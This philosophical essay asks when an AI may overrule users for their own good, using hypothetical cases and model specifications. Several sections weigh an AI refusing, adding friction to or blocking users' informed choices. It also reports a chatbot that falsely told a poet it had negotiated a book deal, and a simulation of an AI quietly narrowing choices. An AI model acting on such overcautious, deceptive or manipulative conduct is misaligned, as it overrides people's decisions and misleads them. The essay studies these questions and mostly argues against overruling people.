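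People may not notice when their agency declines. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* argues that an AI could reduce people's control while leaving them feeling in control. In its simulation, an artificial agent chooses repeatedly among four equally good actions, and an AI recommends one at each step and slightly raises that action's value. The increase is only a two-hundredth as strong as the random changes in value, but after 10,000 steps the agent nearly always picks the same action and collects more reward than before. The simulation includes nothing that pushes the other way, such as boredom or a friend with different tastes, so it can't show how likely this is among people, though it does show why satisfaction is a poor measure of how much choice someone has left.

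In the letters case, somebody could easily find out whether the woman can still write by asking her to write to a bereaved friend without the AI. But her friends might agree that her letters had got worse and still disagree about whether it mattered, and no test of her writing could settle that. By Sharma and colleagues' definition, she isn't disempowered as long as the AI's messages say what she means. If she used to work out what a friend meant to her by writing, though, she has lost something she needed to sense what matters to her, and by the same definition the AI has disempowered her. A perfectionist would say that she is worse off in either case.

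### Asking people who know what they have lost

A test could settle whether people mind the loss, but none of these studies set out to ask them whether they accepted it once they knew. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings record a passing reaction, and most of the experiments on skill ended within an hour or so. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a related gap. Controlled studies can measure what people learn but cover few people, while usage records cover huge numbers of people but mostly show them using skills they already have.

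The closest evidence of regret comes from optional comments that about a quarter of Shen and Tamkin's programmers left after the quiz. Some who had used the AI said they had been "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention to the library. But they had just taken a difficult quiz, and they might have felt differently the next day about a library they would never use again.

A better study could recruit several hundred adults who regularly write to friends and follow them for two years:

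1. Everyone writes a few messages without AI, and says how much of this ability she would give up for the time saved.
2. The researchers randomly give half of them an AI that writes their messages, and the other half an AI that only comments on their drafts. They warn a random half of each group about the possible loss.
3. After a year everyone writes without AI again, and judges who don't know which messages are older compare the two sets.
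4. Each participant sees her own old and new messages, along with the hours she saved, and says whether she accepts the exchange.
5. The groups swap AIs for the second year, with some practice for anyone who has lost the ability. They then answer the same question again and choose which AI to keep.

The swap is needed because people tend to favour whatever life they already lead, as the experience-machine surveys suggest. The warning would test whether information alone changes what people do. The final choice also matters, because some people might say they missed writing and still keep the AI that did it for them.

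If most participants wanted the ability back, an AI that served informed preferences would have reason to warn people early. If most looked at their old letters and were content to let the ability go, anyone who still called it a loss would need a standard other than the participants' preferences. The answers might well be mixed, with people wanting to write to three or four close friends themselves and glad to be rid of their other letters. An AI could easily act on that by asking which friends they were.

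## When may an AI overrule a person for their own good, and who decides?

Suppose everyone agreed that people are better off if they can console a friend, grieve and run their own lives. An AI built on that agreement would still have to do something when a person wanted to give one of these abilities up. Doctors agree that smoking harms their patients, but they may not take the cigarettes out of a patient's coat. Anyone who thinks an AI may go further than the doctors needs an argument like this:

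1. Some capacities matter more to how a person's life goes than whether she gets what she wants.
2. Losing one of them would do this person grave and lasting harm.
3. The AI can tell that it would.
4. The AI is entitled to act on what it can tell.
5. So the AI may overrule her.

Defenders of human nature have mostly argued for the first claim. The other three are harder to establish.

### Soft and hard paternalism

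The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) defines a paternalistic act as one that interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, only because the person interfering thinks it will be good for her. Lying to her or withholding information she has a right to counts, but telling her an unwelcome truth doesn't.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagines a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. Mill thinks a passer-by may seize the man if there is no time to warn him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the man knows the bridge might give way and still wants to cross, the passer-by may only warn him. Seizing him is soft paternalism if he doesn't know about the danger and hard paternalism if he does.

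The American philosopher Joel Feinberg accepted soft paternalism and rejected hard paternalism, at least as a basis for criminal law. Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that Feinberg protected a choice only if it was "voluntary enough". Threats, factual mistakes, strong emotion, bad reasoning and haste all make a choice less voluntary. A choice must be more voluntary if it might do more harm or can't be undone, so giving away a kidney requires far more thought than ordering a third dessert, which requires almost none.

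All the letter writer's requests pass this test, since nobody hurried her and very little depended on any one message. But she never chose whether to keep the ability itself. Ji calls this drifting, a term the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit used for entering a new life through inertia or circumstance rather than by facing a big decision. Soft paternalism gives an AI good reason to raise the question with her, but no reason to do more if she answers that she would rather have the time.

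The voters in the simulation case know the facts and have thought about the move, but because it is permanent, Feinberg's sliding scale would still justify a demanding check. The AI could speak to each of them alone, in case some had voted to please a husband or a neighbour, and ask them all to wait six months. If they still wanted to go, Feinberg would let them, even if most people in their position later regretted it. Arneson illustrates this with young people who take up smoking because it suits their self-image, knowing that older smokers tend to wish they hadn't. On Feinberg's view, the young may decide for their older selves, just as they may take out a loan that their older selves must repay.

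### How much a person's wishes weigh

Arneson thinks Feinberg gives people's wishes too much weight. He argues that even an important right against interference can be overridden when the interference is slight and would prevent enormous harm. A seat belt law barely reduces a driver's control over his life, whereas a religious government that dictated every important choice would remove nearly all of it.

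Arneson describes a young man who wants to end his life because someone else got the job he wanted, his partner left him, or someone else adopted the rabbit he wanted as a pet. The man is sane and knows he would get over it. Feinberg's principle seems to imply that nobody may forcibly stop him, which Arneson cannot accept.

Most people will probably side with Arneson here, and that is enough to refute the claim that informed wishes always come first. But it does little to justify overruling the letter writer. The young man would lose his life over a disappointment he expects to pass, while she would lose one skill, and her preference has lasted for years. Overruling her would also be more intrusive than making someone wear a seat belt, which takes two seconds to fasten. An AI that made her practise would intrude on her friendships every week.

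Arneson also argues that a ban on paternalism is unfair, because it favours people who already choose well over those who, through no fault of their own, are worse at making choices. This is a serious argument for paternalism about dangerous drugs or loans at ruinous interest. For letter-writing, fairness may instead count against paternalism, because the people who rely most on an AI to write probably include many who find writing hardest. If the AI withheld its help to keep everyone in practice, a woman with severe dyslexia would lose more than a retired journalist.

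Overruling a person is also harder to justify if practical reason is one of the capacities worth keeping. The encyclopedia's entry on paternalism points out that if being able to decide for herself is part of a person's good, overruling her takes away some of what it was meant to protect. An AI would have to show that she gained more than she lost, and the gain is clearest when her choice would leave her unable to make any more choices.

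### Selling oneself into slavery

Mill made a well-known exception of this kind for people who sell themselves into slavery. He thought a person's choice is usually evidence that what he chooses is good for him, or at least bearable, and that he will usually do best if others let him pursue his good in his own way. But a man who sells himself gives up all his later freedom. His staying is then no evidence that the life suits him, because he can't leave. The usual reason for respecting his choice no longer applies, so Mill concluded that the principle of freedom can't require "that he should be free not to be free". The encyclopedia's entry applies the same reasoning to drugs that destroy the mind.

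A permanent loss of agency resembles slavery in the respect that mattered to Mill. If the AI left the voters too drowsy and content to form a plan, or able to plan but unable to leave, their presence in the simulation would be no evidence of whether it was good for them. If they could still plan and were free to leave, each day they stayed would be new evidence that it was good for them.

Mill's exception is narrower than it may look. He says the law should treat the contract as void, but a man could still spend his life obeying somebody else, as long as he could leave whenever he liked. Similarly, the AI could run the simulation and refuse only to stop people from leaving. The voters might object that they want to be prevented from leaving, because having the option would make them restless. People sometimes bind themselves for good reasons, as when gamblers ask casinos to turn them away.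 But those bans commonly run for a fixed term, and the AI could offer the voters something similar, perhaps five years without the option to leave, followed by a month to decide about the next five.

Feinberg rejected Mill's reasoning. He held that a person's sovereignty over her own life includes the power to give up all or nearly all of her future freedom. Mill's argument may also rule out too much. Death ends all future freedom, yet many people who would void a slavery contract would let a terminally ill patient choose to die. Mill granted that the "necessities of life" limit his reasoning, since people constantly have to make binding commitments.

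Part of what is wrong with slavery is surely that another person takes control. That objection applies strongly to a simulation in which an AI decides how the members spend their days, but much less to one where they run their own affairs and can't come back, as was roughly the case for many nineteenth-century emigrants to Australia.

### What an AI can tell about someone's good

An AI can warn the letter writer knowing only that she has stopped writing for herself. To overrule her, it would also have to know that the loss is bad for her on the whole. Her messages are poor evidence of that, since she may be phoning her friends every evening. Mill thought that when a danger is uncertain, only the person running the risk can judge whether it is worth taking, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think.

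Ji describes a security guard in Guangdong, China, who wrote poems between twelve-hour shifts and showed them to a chatbot. Over several months it praised the poems, told him it had negotiated a 100,000-yuan advance for a book, and sent him to meet an agent who didn't exist. He eventually took a train to the company's office with more than five hundred printed pages of the conversation. Ji's main argument applies even to systems that are honest and accurate. An AI may be able to predict that a student will be admitted to medical school, or that the voters will report being happy. But it can't settle what either outcome will mean to the people who live through it, because the experience may change what they value.

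If the voters can't fully judge the move in advance, neither can an AI deciding whether to stop them. This uncertainty is a much stronger reason for a reversible trial than for a refusal.

Misreading people is a risk for preference-based systems as well. Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, considers a patient who refuses a treatment she needs because she is afraid of the pain. An AI that served her preferences over her whole future might conclude that she "really" wants the treatment, and then force or trick her into having it. Wright prefers an AI modelled on Kant's idea of respect for persons, which would accept her refusal first and then help her with the fear. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose proposal Wright criticises, recommends building the AI to remain unsure of what she wants and to ask, which makes the danger smaller. Still, the order Wright suggests seems right,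 because the patient can then change her own mind after talking about her fear.

### Refusing, adding friction and preventing

An AI can overrule a person in quite different ways. It can refuse to help with something, make it slower or more awkward to do, or stop the person from doing it at all.

Refusing to help usually interferes least. A man who won't lend his brother money for the races still leaves him free to bet. If one AI declines to write the letters, the woman can write them herself or open another app. But the voters can't build a simulation themselves. If only one system can run it, or every company adopts the same rule, refusing the voters has much the same effect as forbidding the move.

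Mill's discussion of poisons is still a useful guide to friction. He accepted labelling a bottle, since the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that it contains poison. He would also let the law require the seller to record the buyer's name, the quantity and the purpose, mainly to deter murderers. But he objected to requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, which would make poison expensive for everyone and impossible for some people to get. He thought taxing alcohol purely to discourage drinking differed "only in degree" from banning it.

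By Mill's standard, an AI may ask the letter writer once whether she would like to try writing this one herself, but it may not burden her by asking every time or holding each letter back for a day. A middle option is for the AI to offer an outline by default and write the full letter only when she asks. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised such "nudges", argued that some default is unavoidable. A reasonable check is whether the nudge would still be acceptable if she knew exactly what it was for. An outline would pass this check, but deliberately clumsy sentences meant to make her give up and write the letter herself would fail it.

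Preventing someone from doing something goes further than refusing to help them do it. The AI might block other programs, alert the authorities or shut down someone else's simulation. Mill's passer-by could do something comparable only because he was sure of the danger and had no time to give a warning. An AI already in conversation with someone nearly always has time to warn them.

### Choosing for children

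An AI that refuses the parents in the grief case is protecting the children, so it isn't being paternalistic towards the parents. The children can't yet choose anything, and Mill himself put the burden of proof on those who object to protecting a child. Courts already override parents in some medical decisions, for example by ordering a blood transfusion for a child whose family refuses it on religious grounds.

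Those courts know that the child may die, but people disagree about whether a life without grief is worse, so an AI needs a test that doesn't assume the answer. Feinberg offered one in a 1980 essay, *The Child's Right to an Open Future*. He argued that adults hold some rights in trust for children. A small child can't yet choose a religion or a career, but her parents can violate her right to choose one later by closing off her options now. An edit that permanently removed the ability to grieve would close off every way of life that includes mourning.

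Every upbringing closes off some options. A child who grows up on a remote farm probably won't become a concert violinist. In 1972 the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, which closed off many careers. But an Amish teenager can leave and study later, with difficulty, while the children in the grief case could never recover the capacity.

So the AI has a good reason to refuse the permanent edit, much stronger than any it has for refusing the letter writer. That reason is weaker if an injection at eighteen could restore the capacity for grief, because the edit would then prevent grief only in childhood. Even so, an AI could decline to design the change, as a doctor may decline to perform an operation she thinks unwise.

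### Should public power stay out of the good life?

If an AI may sometimes refuse, it still matters whose idea of a good life the refusal is based on. Political philosophers have long argued about this question as it applies to the state. John Rawls held that free people who reason carefully and in good faith will keep disagreeing about how to live. He concluded that a state should not justify its basic laws with a view of the good life that reasonable citizens reject, which is one form of the principle of state neutrality.

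Jonathan Quong extends the objection to gentler methods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that a state that promotes some pursuits because they are better, even without forcing anyone, presumes that some citizens can't form and revise their own idea of a good life, and so denies their equal status. On this view, a government AI that steered people towards writing their own letters would insult them even if they were free to ignore it.

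Joseph Raz disagreed. Wall's *The legacy of Joseph Raz* credits him with joining liberalism to perfectionism, which many people had thought incompatible. Raz held that autonomy is part of a good life, but that it is valuable only when people use it to choose among worthwhile options, and that they need a decent range of these. He therefore thought a state may support many good ways of living and let worthless ones become harder to pursue. He also allowed coercion to prevent people from harming themselves, though his concern for autonomy would limit it.

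A woman can't keep up a correspondence alone, so if nearly everyone she knows lets an AI answer for them, she no longer has a real option to exchange letters with them, even though she is free to write. An AI following Raz's view would have a reason to keep the practice alive, for instance by telling her which of her friends also wanted to write their own letters, but it would have no reason to make the others join in.

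Quong's charge of insult seems too strong in that example. Governments pay for public libraries partly because they think reading is worthwhile, and people who never read rarely feel that this treats them as less than equal. The charge is more convincing when the state makes something harder for people because it thinks they have chosen badly.

Defenders of Raz can also reply that no alternative is neutral. George Sher argued that every government shapes what its citizens want and the consequences of their choices, whether it intends to or not. Laukkonen and colleagues similarly argue that AI is not a neutral tool. If an assistant will write any letter on request, the easiest course is to let it, and over a few years that may change what people want from a friendship.

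This is a good reply to developers who claim that they only give users what they ask for, but it doesn't show that they may steer users however they like. A history teacher can't help influencing her pupils' politics, but she still shouldn't campaign in class.

### A state, a friend or a company

Even if governments must be neutral, a privately owned AI might not have to be. Friends aren't neutral, and a good one might say, "I'm not writing that for you, he's your brother." Arneson notes that Feinberg never clearly says whether his limits on paternalism apply to private people. Gabriel expects that we would choose different principles for individuals, corporations and states, and so for different kinds of AI.

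Like a friend, an AI assistant uses no force, and for now people can leave it for another. But a friend's opinions affect only a handful of people, who also have other friends with other opinions. When a company changes one rule in an assistant with hundreds of millions of users, the advice changes for all of them on the same day. If the rule is mistaken, they may have no second opinion, especially if competitors train their systems in similar ways.

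The company also has something to sell. Mill thought people should generally be free to advise each other to do whatever they are free to do, but he didn't settle whether the law should punish advisers who profit from the result, such as the keepers of gambling houses. He did think liquor dealers' interest in promoting drunkenness justified restrictions on them that would otherwise be unacceptable. A company that earns more when people stop writing for themselves is in a similar position. Its financial interest gives the public a reason to supervise it, but doesn't justify letting it supervise its customers.

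How far an AI may go to protect people should therefore depend on how easily they can do without it. It can tell someone what they may be losing as frankly as a friend would. When it refuses a request that no one else can fulfil, or stops people from doing something, it exercises power much as a state does, and its owners owe people a justification that doesn't depend on sharing the owners' ideals.

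A user can also give an AI more authority to overrule her. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish "consented guidance", in which a person asks the system to hold her to her own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else sets the goals. The letter writer could tell her AI never to write to her sister for her, even if she begged it to on a busy evening. The refusal would still annoy her that evening, but the AI would be following her own rule, which she could cancel on a calmer day.

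### What people have done with "nature"

People with power have often used claims about human nature to keep others subordinate. In 1873 the US Supreme Court let Illinois refuse Myra Bradwell a licence to practise law, and one of the justices wrote of women's "natural and proper timidity and delicacy". Mill had already disputed such claims in *The Subjection of Women* (1869), calling what people took for women's nature "an eminently artificial thing" because nobody had seen how women would turn out if they were free. American states long prosecuted gay men under laws against "the crime against nature", until the Supreme Court struck such laws down in 2003. An AI trained in 1873 on the most respected opinions of the day might well have advised Bradwell, for her own good, to give up the law.

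Many Deaf people, who capitalise the word to mark a culture rather than a medical condition, reject any standard of human nature that makes deafness a defect. They have their own languages, schools, theatre and jokes. In *The Minority Body* (2016), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes defends the view that physical disability is a "mere difference", which she compares with being gay. Disability can make some things harder or impossible, and society often makes it much worse, but in her view it doesn't by itself make a person worse off overall.

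Barnes's view creates a problem for anyone who wants to protect grief. The parents could say that their children would also be merely different, with friendships and pleasures of their own, and that calling them damaged repeats the old mistake about deafness. One answer is that Barnes relies heavily on what disabled people say about their lives, and nobody yet lives the life these parents have in mind. Barnes also denies that her view makes it acceptable to cause disability in other people, because we generally shouldn't change someone drastically without their consent. The AI can object to the edit for that reason without calling anyone defective.

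These objections count most against standards that rank people by how closely they match a norm, and less against a guarantee such as Nussbaum's, which secures a capability and lets the person decide whether and how to use it. But a guarantee that treated spoken conversation as the only real form of company could lead an AI to keep pressing a deaf user to consider an implant. Deaf people would almost certainly notice this problem, even if the hearing people drafting the guarantee did not.

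### Who could be entitled to decide

At present, a small number of developers could impose one view of humanity on a very large number of people. Leo XIV warns of this danger in paragraph 107 of *Magnifica Humanitas*. The risk exists even if the developers have good values. Kass and Nussbaum are both thoughtful, but an AI built on either one's list would treat some people in ways the other would find wrong.

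Laukkonen and colleagues ask when an AI may resist a user's wishes for the sake of her long-term flourishing, and who has the standing to say what flourishing is. They mention individuals, communities, companies and democratic institutions as candidates, but leave both questions open.

Gabriel looks for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, and he discusses three ways of finding them. He thinks it is a mistake to look for the one true moral theory and build it into AI, because even a developer who had found it couldn't prove it to everyone else, and imposing it on them through a powerful technology could become a form of domination.

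The first is to look for principles that people already share, even if for different reasons. Human rights are the best candidate. They would forbid an AI from altering anyone by force and would protect the community members who voted to stay outside the simulation. They offer little guidance about letters. Gabriel adds that people agree more about what they mustn't do to each other than about what they owe each other, and that human rights mainly govern how states treat individuals.

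Another method, from Rawls, is to consider what people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel suggests that they would want AI to be safe and, more tentatively, to leave room for human control. They would probably also want an AI to tell them when they were losing an important ability, and to keep the loss reversible where it could. They seem unlikely to agree to let it overrule an informed adult, because any of them might turn out to be the person whose way of life it would override.

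People could also decide by voting, or by combining their opinions in some other way. Laukkonen and colleagues describe a project in which about a thousand people, chosen to reflect the wider population, helped draft principles that Anthropic then used to train a model. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people worldwide and changed some parts of its published rules that respondents disagreed with, but it rejected some proposals as too risky. The company made the final decision, as any developer would unless the law required otherwise. Voting could also let a majority that values hearing, or grief, build its own idea of a normal life into everyone's assistant.

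Laukkonen and colleagues prefer many centres of oversight to one, with communities adapting AI to their own values. This makes a single mistake less likely to spread everywhere. But communities can be oppressive too. A sect could set up an assistant that advised its daughters against studying, and the parents in the grief case could try different systems until they found one that would make the edit. Local choice works only if there are some rules that no community can switch off, including members' right to consult an outside system and to leave.

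Whoever writes the rules, people need a way to contest them. Manuel Wackenheim could challenge the ban on his show in the French courts and then before a UN committee. Someone whose AI refuses her request for her own good may have nowhere to complain. Until she can find out which rule the AI applied and appeal to a person who can change it, developers have a weak case for letting the AI do more than warn her and, where she can get help elsewhere, decline to help.

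## Ways to write protection into an AI's specification

Even a developer who only wants an AI to warn people has to write down what it should warn them about, and when. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) report in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that leading AI developers around the world have begun to publish model specifications, which describe how they intend their systems to behave, but that there is little independent guidance on how to write one.

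A developer could use a specification to protect human capacities in at least five ways:

- set a floor below which the AI may not let a capacity fall
- give capacity some weight alongside what the person wants
- protect capacity by default, but let an informed person waive the protection
- keep a way of life available in the population as a whole, whatever individuals choose
- allow only what the person would endorse on reflection

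### The letter writer in numbers

Suppose an AI can write all the woman's messages (full delegation), work on them with her (shared work) or leave her to write them alone (no help). Suppose also that we can give each arrangement two scores out of ten, one for how well it gives her what she wants now (good messages with little effort) and one for how well she will be able to write by herself in five years.

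| | What she wants | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Full delegation | 10 | 2 |
| Shared work | 8 | 6 |
| No help | 4 | 9 |

An AI that considered only her wants would choose full delegation. The scores are invented, on the assumption that her wants don't already include staying able to write. If they did, an AI that added a separate score for capacity would count it twice.

### A floor

With a floor of 5 on capacity, the AI can't offer full delegation, so it chooses shared work, which suits her better than no help. She gives up 2 points of what she wants and keeps 4 more points of capacity. Any floor above 2 and up to 6 gives the same result, but a floor of 7 would leave her with no help.

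A floor is easy to state, and outsiders can check whether the AI keeps to it. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to train its chatbot, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) grant that clear rules have these advantages and suit cases where mistakes would be very serious. In other cases they prefer to train good judgment, partly because a narrow rule can affect the rest of a model's behaviour in odd ways. For example, training Claude to always recommend professional help when people discuss their emotions, even when this doesn't help them, might produce a model that generally puts avoiding blame ahead of helping. A rule that users must always write the first paragraph themselves could go wrong in the same way.

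A single floor also treats very different people alike. A woman with severe dyslexia may be unable to reach 5, yet the AI would withhold help until she did. The developer could instead set each person's floor relative to their own starting level, for example no more than a third below it. That works for adults, but it would give a six-year-old almost no protection, because her starting level is so low. A child's floor has to depend on the abilities she could develop.

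*The Right to Grow*, a clause in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), comes close to such a floor. It bars AI companies from stunting children's physical, mental or social growth, or denying them "essential experiences for healthy development". The clause makes no exception for parents who want one. But it doesn't list the essential experiences, so anyone applying it to the grief case would have to decide whether mourning a grandparent is one.

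Some minimum protections don't need a view of human nature. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who supervise AI systems need mental skills that long use of those systems wears away. They want developers and the organisations that use AI to support critical judgement and counteract the loss of skill. A hospital could do this by requiring its endoscopists to work without AI on some days, so that they can still catch the AI's mistakes. Such a rule wouldn't be paternalistic towards the endoscopists, because its purpose is to protect patients.

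The same argument applies to some settings outside hospitals. Askell and colleagues rank support for human oversight of AI above Claude's other priorities, but an AI could leave every off-switch in place while the people in charge gradually lost the ability to tell when to use it. So there is a good case for requiring AI to protect a minimum level of judgement in anyone who oversees it. This case doesn't extend to writing letters of condolence, which people don't need to do to keep an AI under control.

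### A weight on capacity

Instead of ruling anything out, an AI could add the two scores together, after multiplying capacity by a weight *w*:

total = wants + w × capacity

Full delegation then scores 10 + 2w, shared work 8 + 6w, and no help 4 + 9w. Full delegation scores highest when w is below 1/2, shared work when w is between 1/2 and 4/3, and no help when w is above 4/3.

| Weight on capacity | Full delegation | Shared work | No help | The AI chooses |
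|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 4 | Full delegation |
| 1 | 12 | 14 | 13 | Shared work |
| 2 | 14 | 20 | 22 | No help |

A weight lets the AI respond to how badly someone wants help. Suppose the woman's husband dies and she has two hundred letters to answer. Shared work might now score only 4 on her wants, and no help 0. Even if the capacity scores stayed the same, an AI with w = 1 would switch to full delegation, which would total 12 points against 10 and 9 for the other two options. An AI with a floor of 5 would still require her to do part of the work.

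Nobody knows what w should be. At 1.3 the AI works with her, and at 1.4 it stops helping. The value also depends on the scales, so a developer who scored capacity out of a hundred would need a w one tenth as large to get the same results. At any fixed weight, a convenient enough service can outweigh the loss of the ability. A company that earns more when people delegate more has a reason to keep w low, and users could not easily find out what it was.

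In practice, developers describe the balance in words. Askell and colleagues want Claude to give "appropriate weight to the long-term flourishing of the user", and also to attend to the user's immediate desires and right to decide about her own life. Two people could agree with this while one had a weight of 0.4 in mind and the other 1.4. Training then determines the weight, possibly without anyone having chosen it.

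OpenAI used stronger language in *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 2026 statement by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, which says AI "should maximize human empowerment". The statement is about superintelligence and shouldn't be read as a policy on letters, but anyone who wrote the phrase into a specification would have to define empowerment. If it means what people can do by themselves, the AI maximises it by giving the letter writer no help, but if it means what people can get done with an AI, full delegation might be the most empowering of the three arrangements.

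### A default that she can waive

The AI could start by sharing the work, explain why, and switch to full delegation for anyone who still insisted. People who didn't much mind sharing the work would get 8 and 6, and those who insisted on delegation would get 10 and 2. This fits Mill's view that we may warn an adult about an unsafe bridge but not stop him from crossing it.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public account of how its models should behave, already works largely this way. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which no user can override, from defaults, which users can change. The hard rules mostly concern catastrophic risks, physical harm, breaking the law and attempts to get around the rules themselves. OpenAI keeps them few because it doesn't want to be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". For example, someone who wants a business plan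 for a tobacco company should get it without first having to defend the tobacco trade. It would be strange to require more justification from the letter writer.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, lists five underlying values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains human agency as strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves", and reports that OpenAI added defaults on supporting it. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) notes that most of the rules remain defaults and that, by OpenAI's own account, its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

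How well a default protects people depends heavily on how they can change it. In its March account, OpenAI said the model may adjust its tone or style based on hints in the conversation, but should depart from truthfulness or objectivity only if someone explicitly asks. If hints were enough to change the default on agency, the woman's few hundred requests for finished letters would count as evidence that she wanted them, and the protection would disappear as gradually as her ability did. If the change required an explicit instruction, she would have to make the decision that she never made in the original story.

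It also matters who can waive the protection. OpenAI lets companies that build products on its models change many defaults, and Anthropic gives such companies similar powers, within limits. The company behind a greeting-card app could therefore switch the protection off for all its customers. That might be reasonable for birthday cards, but the letter writer would lose the protection without having waived it.

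Waivers usually fail because people agree to them without thinking, as most of us do with cookie notices. A user who sees the waiver when she first signs up will probably accept it before she knows what it means. The AI would do better to ask after six months, when it could show her the last letter she wrote by herself and tell her when she wrote it. It could also let the waiver lapse after a year.

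People may also keep whatever default they are given. The Californian electricity customers mostly kept whichever service they already had, and letter writers might do the same. The company that chose the default would then have decided for nearly everyone, even though each of them was free to change it.

### Keeping other ways of life available

The designs so far consider one person at a time, but correspondence involves at least two people. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 adults, 700 want full delegation, 200 want shared work and 100 want no help, and the AI gives each what they want. By the scores above, their average capacity will be 3.5.

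If the AI had to keep the average at 5, it would have to move 375 people from full delegation to shared work against their wishes. But if it only had to keep letter writing available, it wouldn't have to move anyone, because 300 people would still be writing at least part of their own letters. It would need to help those 300 find one another, and to stay good at shared work even though most customers didn't use it.

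This second rule is much easier to defend, but it doesn't help the woman who loses her ability without noticing. Her only comfort would be that other people still wrote. Nobody knows how many writers are enough, and the number depends on how many other writers each one knows. Three hundred is plenty if they know each other, but probably too few if each has two friends who write and a hundred who don't. As the number fell, a strict version of the rule would also give the AI a reason to discourage the last writers' children from stopping. That would be unfair to the children, who have no special duty to keep up a custom for the rest of the town.

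A rule against widespread germ-line changes, which are genetic changes that people pass on to their descendants, would apply the same idea to the grief case. Under such a rule, an AI might help a few families have children who couldn't grieve, but it would refuse to help make the change common. There would then always be people who could grieve and could tell the others what it was like. Similarly, Mill valued "experiments of living" because we learn which ways of life are good by seeing people live different ones.

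A limit of this kind is an odd response if the edit harms the children, because it still permits the harm in rare cases. If the edit doesn't harm them, parents who apply after the quota is full can fairly object that other parents were allowed to use it. The rule makes most sense when nobody knows whether the edit is harmful, but even then the first children bear the risk for everyone else.

The limit also has to apply to the total across generations, rather than to each one separately. If doctors edited one embryo in twenty in every generation, and edited people had as many children as anyone else, fewer than half of the relevant genes would be in their original form after fourteen generations. To enforce this limit, somebody would have to keep a register of who carried the edit, which many people who favoured the limit would dislike.

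### What she would endorse on reflection

Askell and colleagues accept the kinds of reliance on Claude that a person "would endorse on reflection". For instance, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. The situation changes if she has told Claude that she wants to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that the dependence is bad for her. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares whether she has other people to turn to.

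In the numerical example, this means using the letter writer's own weight on capacity. If on reflection she gave her ability a weight of 0.3, full delegation would score 10.6 points and shared work 9.8, so the AI would write the letter for her. If she gave it a weight of 1, the AI would work with her. The developer doesn't have to decide how much letters matter, and different people can get different answers.

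But the AI has to guess what weight she would settle on after reflection, and a wrong guess may be hard to detect. A model trained by people who love letters might predict that nearly everyone would love letters if they thought about it. The answer also depends on when she reflects, since after five years of full delegation she may be quite happy with it. Coherent extrapolated volition has the same problems, for all of humanity and over a much longer period.

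OpenAI has tried to limit how far its models act on guesses about users' wishes. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the October version of the spec warning against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. GPT may consider how a user would respond to new information or a chance to think, and it may raise the matter with her. It should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. Mowshowitz says more bluntly that the AI should warn people that they are being idiots and then let them go ahead.

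OpenAI wants the person to actually reflect, whereas Anthropic's wording refers to what she would conclude if she did. The two may often lead to the same behaviour, because Askell and colleagues also want Claude to respect decisions about a user's own life after voicing any concerns. The behaviour differs when nobody raises the subject. Actual reflection is safer, since the woman can tell the AI that it has misjudged her. But it takes up her time, and few people who ask for a thank-you note want to examine their lives. An AI could reasonably use its prediction of what she would conclude to decide when to ask her, and then act on her answer.

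OpenAI's example is a single angry email that the user might regret. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. This example has the same weakness as a guide to the letters case, because the letter writer could reread every message the AI ever wrote for her and be pleased with all of them.

### Which texts take a view of human life

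Of these texts, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* gives the clearest account of what human nature consists of. It says AI "should not supplant the foundational relationships that give life meaning", and names family, friendship, faith communities and local connections. It also calls for AI systems that are "designed to empower, rather than enfeeble their users". The preamble criticises an "influential fringe" that favours altering or replacing humanity.

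By early December 2026, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed. They include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the president of the National Association of Evangelicals. This is good evidence that people with very different beliefs can agree on a list, which defenders of the preference-based view tend to doubt. But the agreement may be partly due to the wording, which let Bannon and Rice sign without saying what they think threatens the family, a question on which they could easily disagree.

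The signatories also avoided the hardest question, which is what to do when two of their principles conflict. Their declaration opposes enfeeblement, but it also provides that people should "choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". The letter writer has chosen to delegate, and it is making her weaker. One signatory, the technology institute of the American trade union federation AFL-CIO, wanted work included too, and published a statement calling it "an essential element of human dignity". Others could presumably have argued for art or prayer.

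The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) shows wide support for the general aims. The institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI and has signed the declaration, surveyed 1,004 likely US voters online in February 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. It found that 72 per cent agreed that AI should not supplant the relationships that give life meaning, and 76 per cent agreed with the principle behind the Right to Grow. Some agreement was to be expected, since few people would say they favour stunting children's growth.

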